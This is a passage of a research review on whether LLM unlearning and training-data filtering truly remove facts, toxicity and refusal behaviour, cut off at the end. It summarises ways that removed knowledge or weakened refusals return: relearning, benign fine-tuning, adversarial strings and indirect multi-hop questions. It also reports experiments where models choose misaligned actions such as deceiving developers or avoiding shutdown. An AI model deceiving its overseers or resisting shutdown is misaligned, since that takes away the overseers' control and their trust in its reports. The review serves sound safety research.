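In Deeb and Roger's experiments, the random birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning mostly returned after RMU, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. If the original model answers nearly every question correctly, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one set of facts learned in fine-tuning.

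Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison, *Anatomy of Unlearning*. They built DUAL, a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts, each rated by how well known it is. They compared unlearning a fact directly from a pretrained model with first fine-tuning the model on that fact and then unlearning it. The extra fine-tuning made forgetting smoother and more stable, and the model retained 10–50% more of what it was meant to keep. Direct unlearning was unstable and tended either to let facts return or to wreck the model.

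Models learn TOFU's facts about invented authors during fine-tuning, but they learn dangerous biology during pretraining, so good results on TOFU probably overstate how well a method would remove dangerous biology. Models also pick up toxicity during pretraining, so comparing it with TOFU's facts requires the same caution. If toxicity returned after unlearning and an invented author's profession did not, the cause might be the stage at which the model learned each.

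### Slow return and closeness to a retrained model

Das and Roy edit a small, carefully chosen set of weights, partly to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover. They briefly trained each method's model on the forgotten subject, starting from a WMDP score of about 40% in every case. Scores rose for every method. At later checkpoints, their own method had recovered less than the fastest-recovering ones but had still regained a good deal, and they describe the result as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

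Slow recovery is hard to interpret because it could mean either that less of the knowledge is left or that the edit has made the model harder to train. Deeb and Roger object that most counts of the training steps needed for recovery lack a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built such a model to measure how close unlearning comes to reproducing it, not how fast facts return. They trained small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. They then repeated the training with only the second set to produce the reference model.

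Gradient ascent and NPO left models about twice as far from the reference as methods that steer a model back towards its state before it learned the facts. Yang and Yeung call the first group suppression and the second restoration. Gradient ascent pushes the probability of a fact far below what a model that had never learned it would assign. This unusually low probability is a trace of the fact, so the removal would fail under the strict definition.

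That comparison used the sentences from training. Models that were close enough to the reference on those sentences still predicted the forgotten facts much better in new wordings than a model that had never learned them. Their loss was lower by 2.82 on average, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Most models from the restoration method that uses an ordinary training loss also failed on new wordings, as did most from gradient ascent and NPO. Methods that edited the weights directly produced more even forgetting across wordings but damaged the facts that were meant to be kept.

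Even a retrained model is an imprecise standard. Yang and Yeung found that repeating the same retraining could shift the loss on a fact by 0.93, because training is partly random. When they set fixed pass marks for forgetting, retention and recovery from relearning, the retrained model passed all of them in only one of 45 trials.

### The wrapper account

Much of the discussion about behaviours starts from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which argues that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model is able to do and usually adds a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that stays intact. DPO similarly leaves the toxic vectors in GPT-2 intact and bypasses them, although this change was spread over the whole model, while Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in a few neurons.

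In their clearest experiment, they trained a small model to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. Afterwards it seemed unable to count "a", but deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved its counting of "a" again. Further training also restored the skill, in 100 to 3,000 steps depending on what the model had seen in pretraining, compared with about 4,500 steps for a model that had never learned to count "a".

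The researchers also tested removing something closer to a behaviour, using models that write children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them in three ways to stop. They then trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a model pretrained on stories without twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during this training.

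| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, first way | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists trained away, second way | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, third way | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and fourth rows make the fairest comparison, because both models started at 12%. The model that had once written twists reached 56% in 30 steps, while the other was still at 44% after 300. These percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the gap between 56% and 31% would be four stories. The training loss is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

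This is a good test of whether fine-tuning removed something, because it includes a model that never had the behaviour. It is less useful for telling whether a skill or a tendency returned, because the table shows how often twists appear, which reflects tendency. A model may have kept the skill of writing twists throughout and regained only the tendency to use it.

### How little training weakens refusal

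Refusing harmful requests is also a tendency that developers add in post-training, and fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. Early results suggested it was extremely fragile. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the drop in refusals sometimes reaches its full size after as few as 100 harmless examples.

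The most thorough measurements are more mixed. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each for 200 steps on one of five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions, while the other 54 kept most of their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, and its weakened versions made with a light form of fine-tuning complied with 34–59%. The larger Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. General instruction-following data caused most of the weakening, while school mathematics and medical questions usually had little effect.

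Cao and colleagues then asked whether the weakened models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained linear probes on each original model to tell the two kinds of request apart, and applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the probe's scores were:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score for harmful requests} - \text{mean score for harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

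At the last token of the request, $d'$ stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, it fell to a median of 38% in the versions with weakened refusal and 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side there, and those that a model complied with had moved furthest.

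Some of the change at the later token was unrelated to harm. A probe that distinguishes long requests from short ones also had its separation fall there, to 72% where refusal held and 58% where refusal weakened. But the harmfulness probe followed the loss of refusal much more closely.

Here the same training could have changed both the model's tendency to refuse and something like knowledge, its distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it changed only the tendency. This fits the view that a model's inclinations can change while its knowledge stays the same. It isn't proof, because a probe shows that information is present in the activations but doesn't show that the model uses it. No one was trying to remove the distinction, either, so the result can't show that it would be harder to unlearn than refusal.

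*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for why refusal is fragile. Post-training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or it may change only a small part of the weights. Another possibility is that the model drifts back towards its old behaviour because it saw far more data in pretraining. If this last explanation is right, it should also make tendencies from pretraining hard to remove and tendencies from post-training easy to lose. It would also explain why birthdays learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than dates learned in pretraining.

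None of these experiments measures how much training it takes to bring back insults. Complying with a harmful request also doesn't always mean producing harmful text. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied more often than they gave harmful answers. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by counting lectures and safe alternatives separately from compliance.

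### Comparing the figures

These results don't show that facts return more completely than behaviours, or that behaviours return faster. Deeb and Roger's 88% is a ratio of test scores in which guessing counts for a good deal, while the 34–59% for Llama is the share of requests it complied with, which started near zero. Deeb and Roger trained their models on 628 forgotten questions with the correct answers, while the 100 harmless examples in the refusal experiments had nothing to do with harmful requests. Deeb and Roger also started with models that had gone through unlearning, and the refusal experiments started with models that had gone through ordinary post-training.

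A fair comparison would use the same unlearning method and relearning test for both facts and behaviours. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) partly does this by applying relearning to harmful knowledge, memorized text and particular unwanted words or phrases. Avoiding a word is closer to a behaviour than to a fact, but it is much narrower than being polite. The paper also scores the three targets differently, using another model's judgement for the knowledge, overlap with the original for the memorized text, and a yes-or-no check for the words. Atil and colleagues applied one loss to both dangerous knowledge and toxicity, but they compared scores from straight after unlearning, not after relearning.

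A deeper problem with applying Deeb and Roger's test to toxicity is that the test needs items that cannot be inferred from one another. Suppose a researcher made a model unlearn its rudeness, then trained it to insult people who ask about trains. The model would probably also insult people who ask about the weather, but so might a model that had never been rude, because models learn to be rude in general from examples on one subject. This behaviour therefore would not show whether the old tendency had survived.

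The test has the same problem with skills. Deeb and Roger say it can't cover the ability to write code, because practice on some programming tasks helps with others, and they left skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP. The test therefore suits isolated facts but not anything more general, such as a skill, a tendency or a body of connected knowledge.

Unlearning may have removed a model's inclination to be rude even if the model becomes rude again after training on harmless text. Such text contains no insults to learn from, so the rudeness would seem to have been there all along, but it can still teach a model to go along with whatever a user wants. A model with the skill to write insults might then start writing them for users who are rude first.

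Researchers could instead train a model to have many arbitrary habits, such as insulting people who mention trains, answering questions about tax in verse and ending replies about cheese with a proverb. They could then make it unlearn all the habits, retrain it on half of them and test the other half. Learning to answer tax questions in verse gives no information about how to end replies about cheese, so the habits would be nearly as independent as random birthdays. However, they would be unusually like facts, because the model would have to memorize each pairing of topic and response separately.

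For general rudeness, researchers would still need a comparison like the one for plot twists, in which they train both the unlearned model and one that was never rude and see which picks up the behaviour sooner. The second model would have to be trained without rude text from the start and be as capable as the first in other respects.

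## Whether leaving text out of training prevents the fact or the behaviour

To get a comparison model that was never rude, researchers have to leave rude text out of its training data from the start. Developers also use this approach, called filtering, as a safeguard, because nobody can extract information that a model never learned. The results seem to show the sharpest contrast yet between facts and behaviours. Leaving out text about dangerous biology keeps most of that knowledge out of a model, even after a great deal of further training. But models trained on only a little abusive text still produce some abuse, and can be harder to correct afterwards than models trained on more of it.

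### Models that never read about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To choose what to leave out, they had another model list the technical terms in the WMDP benchmark's forget set, which contains 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strict filter dropped every training document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A looser filter passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

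WMDP's questions are a poor measure on their own, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology section. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, while guessing would score 25%. Strict filtering therefore removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder version of the test, the model is given only the question, and its answer is whichever of the four options it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

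The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens from the hazardous documents. The filtered models resisted this training for much longer than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that turns a model's activations on dangerous texts away from their original direction. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same training didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the facts out of the model, because harmless text can restore access to suppressed facts but can't supply facts that a model never learned.

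Filtering did not stop the models from using the facts removed from their training data when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered these well, presumably because they had learned to read abstracts from papers about other subjects.

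### Models that read less abuse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered toxic text out of the training data for models with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed web documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and the strictest threshold left 61% of the data. Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the fewest toxic continuations, so filtering does weaken the tendency. But they were also the worst at recognizing toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The model that recognized it best was trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed. This matters even to a developer who only wants a polite model, because politeness depends partly on knowing which words to avoid.

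In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether including toxic text in pretraining might therefore help once developers correct the model afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

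They then steered each model as it generated text. They trained a probe on every attention head (one of the units in a layer's attention part) to separate toxic from harmless text, picked the 30 heads whose probes did this best, and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity. In the table, toxicity is Perspective's rating from 0 to 100, ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minorities and other groups, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

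| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

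Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score to 16.3 and the clean model's only to 36.3, with almost the same loss for both. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, which means that the probability it typically assigned to the correct next token fell by 46% instead of 24%. The 4chan model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappeared under heavier steering. With medium steering it scored 14.3, about as toxic as the clean model with strong steering, which scored 13.3 and had about the same loss.

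Toxic data helped with DPO too. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 27.5. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, there was hardly any difference between them, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with automatically generated strings. The 4chan model complied with 77 of 200 harmful requests and the clean model with 92, a difference that could well be due to chance.

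Anyone who has the weights can switch steering off, and DPO mostly bypassed the toxic vectors in GPT-2 rather than removing them. So Li and colleagues measured how well a developer can suppress toxicity, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard it is for someone else to give a model the missing knowledge. Since a model could do well on one test and badly on the other, the finding that training on toxic data makes toxicity easier to suppress doesn't conflict with the finding that filtering keeps biology knowledge out of a model.

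### Why rare topics are hard to steer

Li and colleagues explain their result by the way models store many features in limited space. A model that represents more features than its activations have dimensions can't give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

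$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the sport direction. Moving an activation 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the sport direction, and the model gets worse at writing about football. With an overlap of 0.3, the activation would move only 3 units along the sport direction. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it.

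The evidence from Olmo-1B is weaker. On average, probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. However, more heads reached high accuracy in the model trained with toxic data, and steering uses only the best heads.

Nothing in this explanation is specific to toxicity. The features in the toy model were short sequences of symbols, so a rare scientific topic should be as entangled as a rare style of speech. If Li and colleagues are right, training a model on more text about dangerous biology should also make it easier to steer the model away from the subject. The benefit of "bad" data would then depend on how common something is in training, regardless of whether it is a fact or a tendency.

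### The hypothesis about knowledge and propensities

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also concluded that developers should not simply delete harmful text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data that included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm, dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and moral lessons. They also marked unsafe passages with a tag. The full set of methods cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

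According to O'Brien and colleagues, this team and Li's both found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models less resistant to certain attacks after safety training. Both teams suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, "which do not require precise knowledge to be exhibited". They think it doesn't apply to scientific and technical knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They hypothesize that filtering can be a robust safeguard for such knowledge.

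One experiment used two of the models from Maini and colleagues, one of which had trained on filtered data. Both were trained for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying.

The result fits the hypothesis, but the two attacks differ in what they teach the model. The 3,900 examples demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures, and a model that has seen thousands of requests granted will probably grant the next one. The biology documents contain related information but not necessarily the answers to the test questions. Examples in a prompt differ in the same way. Someone who has read 16 compliant replies can easily write another, but wouldn't know the answer to a new question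 about viruses after reading 16 others. Deeb and Roger's relearning test is unsuitable for toxicity for the same reason.

Before any further training, the contrast between facts and behaviour is also smaller than it seems, because leaving text out had a partial effect on both. Filtering removed nearly half of the biology model's advantage over guessing. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean Olmo model scored about a third lower than the one whose training data included 10% 4chan posts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because most training sets contain far less abuse than that.

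### How many documents the knowledge comes from

According to the hypothesis, filtering works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from few documents. These two reasons can be tested separately with medicine, which contains precise facts but appears all over the web. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One of their filters removed whole documents, while another removed only the medical words and phrases.

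The largest models trained with either filter scored around chance on two medical exams, and their scores in unrelated subjects held up. To measure the effect more precisely, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one did. It would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used for the model trained with the finer filter, and about 1/30 of that used for the model trained with the document filter. So filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge that is spread over many documents, provided the filter catches the scattered mentions.

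Model size also probably doesn't explain the difference between the biology and toxicity results. The toxicity experiments used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the biology experiments used models with 6.9 billion, but filtering worked for medicine at 1.8 billion. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models within the range they tested.

Imperfect filters may matter more for toxicity than for facts. *Optimus* (2025) reports that after toxic samples were removed from fine-tuning data, the ones a classifier missed still made the model toxic. A model might learn from a few missed insults to insult people about anything, whereas it would learn only what is on a few missed pages about a virus.

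Models can also learn skills from text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short French quotations in its English training documents. A filter that works on whole documents would have kept these because they were almost entirely in English.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues found a related difference when they estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question and often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, they usually didn't contain the answer, and a document that influenced one question tended to influence others of the same type, for instance by demonstrating a procedure. Leaving out the documents that state a fact should therefore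 prevent a model from learning it, but to prevent a kind of reasoning, a developer would have to leave out demonstrations of it on every subject. In this respect a skill resembles toxicity more than it resembles a fact, although the hypothesis contrasts only toxicity with facts.

The breadth of what is filtered out explains these cases better than whether it is knowledge or a propensity. Filtering works when the model can't use the remaining text to infer what was removed. A habit of insulting only users who mention trains should then be as easy to filter out as the fact that an author's father was a florist. A developer could leave out the few pages that display the habit, and nothing in the other pages would teach the model to single out those users.

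### Half a novel or half a library

How durable filtering seems depends heavily on the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training text, then trained the resulting models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens to predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text without fully restoring the missing biology knowledge.

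A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little to learn medicine from. The model must mainly have learned how biomedical papers are written, which is enough to predict much of their text. The loss covers every word in a paper, while WMDP tests particular facts. Someone who knew only that a tiny amount of training had undone the filtering might have guessed that the filtering had targeted a style or a tendency.

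A single subject therefore contains both precise and imprecise targets. O'Brien and colleagues could accept this, since their hypothesis stresses precision. But it means that comparing biology questions with toxicity scores confounds the kind of target with the kind of measure. A fairer test would measure how much text it takes to restore the *style* of biology papers and the *style* of 4chan posts in models trained on neither.

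### Whether a model has to know what it should avoid

If toxicity and knowledge differ as hypothesised, a model should need examples of abuse to learn to avoid abuse but shouldn't need medical knowledge to learn to avoid medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested the second prediction by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer others normally, then asking them new questions of both kinds.

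The model that had never seen medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model can therefore learn to avoid medicine without knowing about it, but how filtering affects later training depends heavily on the method used.

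Rathi and Radford suggest that the model refused by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abuse often consists of ordinary words in an abusive context. Training data with no insults in it still contains "pig", "ugly" and "your mother". If Rathi and Radford are right, filtered models should also be bad at telling medical topics apart, and they were. Probes on their activations could separate medical from other words almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease.

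This plausibly explains why filtering out toxicity weakens the ability to recognize it, and the explanation doesn't depend on toxicity being a tendency. Some knowledge also consists of ordinary words arranged in a particular way. A recipe for a poison might use only the names of kitchen products, so a model that had never read it would have no unfamiliar words to alert it.

### Leaving out text about AI

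Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) present the clearest challenge to the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They used the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* and trained another without most of the text that discusses AI systems, about 9% of the data. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned action that respected the developers' intentions and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

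They also trained two models on the unfiltered data plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behave well for one model and badly for the other. They based these documents on some of the questions and held out the rest as a check. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept aside |
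|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly shifted a tendency here, though the scenarios are simple and a random choice would be misaligned 50% of the time. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time.

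The tendency may have shifted because it depends on something like a belief. A model that has read that AI systems scheme may scheme when told that it is an AI system. The filter removed statements from which the model could form the belief that AI systems scheme. This is compatible with the view that a tendency is not a form of knowledge, because what people believe often affects what they are inclined to do. It also means that a developer can sometimes change a tendency by leaving out descriptions of it. Abuse is probably different, since a model more likely learns to insult people from insults than from reports that people insult each other.

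One result is similar to that of the 4chan experiment. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra stories may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. They trained each version only once, so the difference could partly be chance.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, which suggests a difference between facts and behaviours. If a developer wants a model not to know a fact, it is enough that the fact is absent. But a model that has read no abuse still has to reply when a user is abusive, and filtering doesn't teach it how. The contrast is only partial, because a model without medical knowledge also has to reply to patients. One of Rathi and Radford's models wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A developer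 would want it to admit ignorance or refer the patient to a doctor, and someone has to teach it that behaviour too.

### Training against the text, and weights made to be deleted

Developers can also train a model against the text they filter out. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted normal pretraining every 50 steps to take one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of PubMed text to match an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Applying RMU after filtering raised this only to 0.15 million tokens. Gradient ascent works badly on finished models, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps could repair the damage to other subjects.

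*IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies the same idea to toxicity. Its method estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than uncensored ones and up to three times less toxic than models treated with methods such as DPO. These comparisons don't include plain filtering, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from training against the toxic tokens and how much from not learning from them.

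Distillation is another way to keep a target out of a new model. The developer makes one model unlearn the target, then trains a fresh model to imitate its predictions. The fresh model shouldn't inherit facts that the first model merely suppresses, because it learns only from the first model's outputs. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025), who applied this method to models with up to 500 million parameters and tested them with up to 500 steps of further training. The method robustly suppressed capabilities, as filtering did for biology.

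In principle, distillation also works for tendencies. A new model trained to imitate a polite one should learn to reply politely, because it sees examples of civil replies, which filtering does not provide. What else it learns would depend on the texts used for distillation. If none of them contain requests for insults, the new model might never learn to write insults, even if the polite model still could.

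Gradient routing trains a model on all the text but confines what it learns from chosen texts to particular weights, which the developer can later delete. Rathi and Radford note that the method is promising for handling imperfect labels, because the model may learn to sort unlabelled texts of the same kind. It could also provide the direct comparison that the filtering studies lack. Researchers could route a narrow fact, a broad subject, a narrow habit and general rudeness to separate sets of weights in one model, delete each set in turn, and test which of the four the model can still produce.

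## How far a removal spreads beyond the examples used

To make a model unlearn something, developers train it on a few hundred or a few thousand example texts and hope that it loses all of the knowledge or skill those texts represent. Ryle thought skills were many-track dispositions, meaning that each can show itself in many different ways. If he was right, any set of examples covers only a fraction of those ways, so a model might fail on the examples and still succeed everywhere else. Facts might seem easier to remove completely, since one sentence is enough to state a fact.

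### Working out a deleted fact from the ones that remain

The sentence that a developer deletes may follow from others that she keeps. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose unlearning removes this statement, but the model still knows five others about the family:

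- Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Camila's child is Zoe, and Wyatt's sister is Zoe.

If we ignore stepchildren and half-sisters, each line is enough to infer that Wyatt is Camila's child. To prevent that inference, the developer must delete the statement about Wyatt's mother and at least one statement from each pair. Removing the original target therefore requires deleting at least four of the six statements, including the target itself.

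In general, let $K$ be the facts a model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ everything that follows from the remaining facts by a set of rules $R$. Wu and colleagues call the unlearning of a fact $k$ deep if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

One study tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 400 family relationships among 100 invented people and 48 rules for deriving some relationships from others. The methods could remove a target statement with little damage. But when the aim was to remove a single fact so that it could no longer be derived from other facts, the methods either left it derivable or removed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts.

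A model can fail this test even if the fact is no longer in its weights. A model retrained from scratch without the sentence about Camila's child would also fail if its training data included the other five. Deep unlearning therefore requires more than removal as defined so far.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to meet the demand while deleting as little as possible. Their method searches for the routes by which a model could reconstruct a fact. For instance, a model could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that they have the same father. The method then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every route it has found and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Gemma4-31B, with every score between 0 and 1.

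| Facts in the forget set | Weakening of the routes | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

The score of exactly zero in the third row probably doesn't show forgetting. The questions had five options, one of them "Unknown", so a model that guessed at random would still have matched some of its old answers. The zero suggests that the model had stopped answering such questions normally. Its MMLU score hardly fell. On Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning hardly declined under any of the three forget sets, and the minimum cut weakened the routes almost as much as the full deletion did, by 0.926 against 0.963. But the minimum cut also changed about a quarter of the nearby answers, nearly as many as the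 full deletion did.

### Why a model that combines facts is hard to edit

These results illustrate a general argument. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ together imply $C$, that a model knows all three, and that a developer wants it to lose only $C$. If the model can draw inferences, she has three options:

1. She can delete $A$ or $B$ as well, and so lose something she wanted to keep.
2. She can damage the model's ability to draw inferences, which would make it useless for much else.
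3. She can train it to avoid this one inference while still making others of the same form.

The third option is the only attractive one, but it requires an exception for one pair of facts, and neural networks tend to learn simpler rules. The model would probably learn a shallow block that a reworded question could bypass. So developers can't expect to remove whatever set of facts they choose from a model that reasons well, and the better it reasons, the fewer sets they can remove cleanly. They have the best chance with facts that have few connections to other facts, such as a private person's date of birth.

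The argument limits which sets of facts a developer can remove, but a developer willing to delete everything about Camila's family can still do so. It also depends on the model combining $A$ and $B$ when it matters, and Weatherson's puzzle solver shows that knowing the relevant facts doesn't guarantee this.

A similar limit applies to removing skills, because writing secure code takes much of the same understanding of flaws as breaking into a network. The limit mostly doesn't apply to tendencies, because no set of true statements implies that a model will insult people. A developer who removes that tendency needn't worry that the model will deduce it again, although the model might still reason its way to an insult on a particular occasion.

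### Asking for the fact indirectly

A different problem arises when unlearning blocks only some of the ways to reach a fact that is still in the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine facts. Suppose a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and a tester asks on which continent he held citizenship. If the model answers "Europe", it may have used the fact that it will no longer state.

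Chains like this are one of six forms of question in the benchmark. The others require the model to apply a general rule to a case, to recognize someone under another name, to find what several things have in common, to eliminate alternatives, or to reason backwards from a false consequence. Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to three models and measured

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

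separately for direct questions and for each indirect form. Of the 108 comparisons this allows, forget quality was lower for the indirect form in 62. That is only a modest majority. But 17 of the 18 combinations of model and method had at least one indirect form on which the model had forgotten less than on direct questions, so somebody who tried all six would usually find a better way in. For example, subtracting a "task vector" (the change in weights that fine-tuning on the target produces) gave Llama-3.1-8B a forget quality of 59% on direct questions, 64% on chains and 28% on backward reasoning. An evaluation that used only direct questions and chains, as most do, would have missed the leak.

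Qian and colleagues then tried to recover answers the models seemed to have forgotten. They sampled several answers instead of taking the most likely one, repeated key words in the question, or stored the weights less precisely, which can erase the small changes unlearning made. The recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. They conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses the direct route to a fact and leaves the relations around it intact.

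Part of this difference may come from guessing. There are fewer continents than countries, and a French name is a strong hint, so a model that had lost the fact could still often say "Europe". In a few cases accuracy on an indirect form rose after unlearning, which suggests that the methods also changed how the models answered. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can express a fact in many ways, and that preventing one often leaves others available.

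### Training a model to fail at a task

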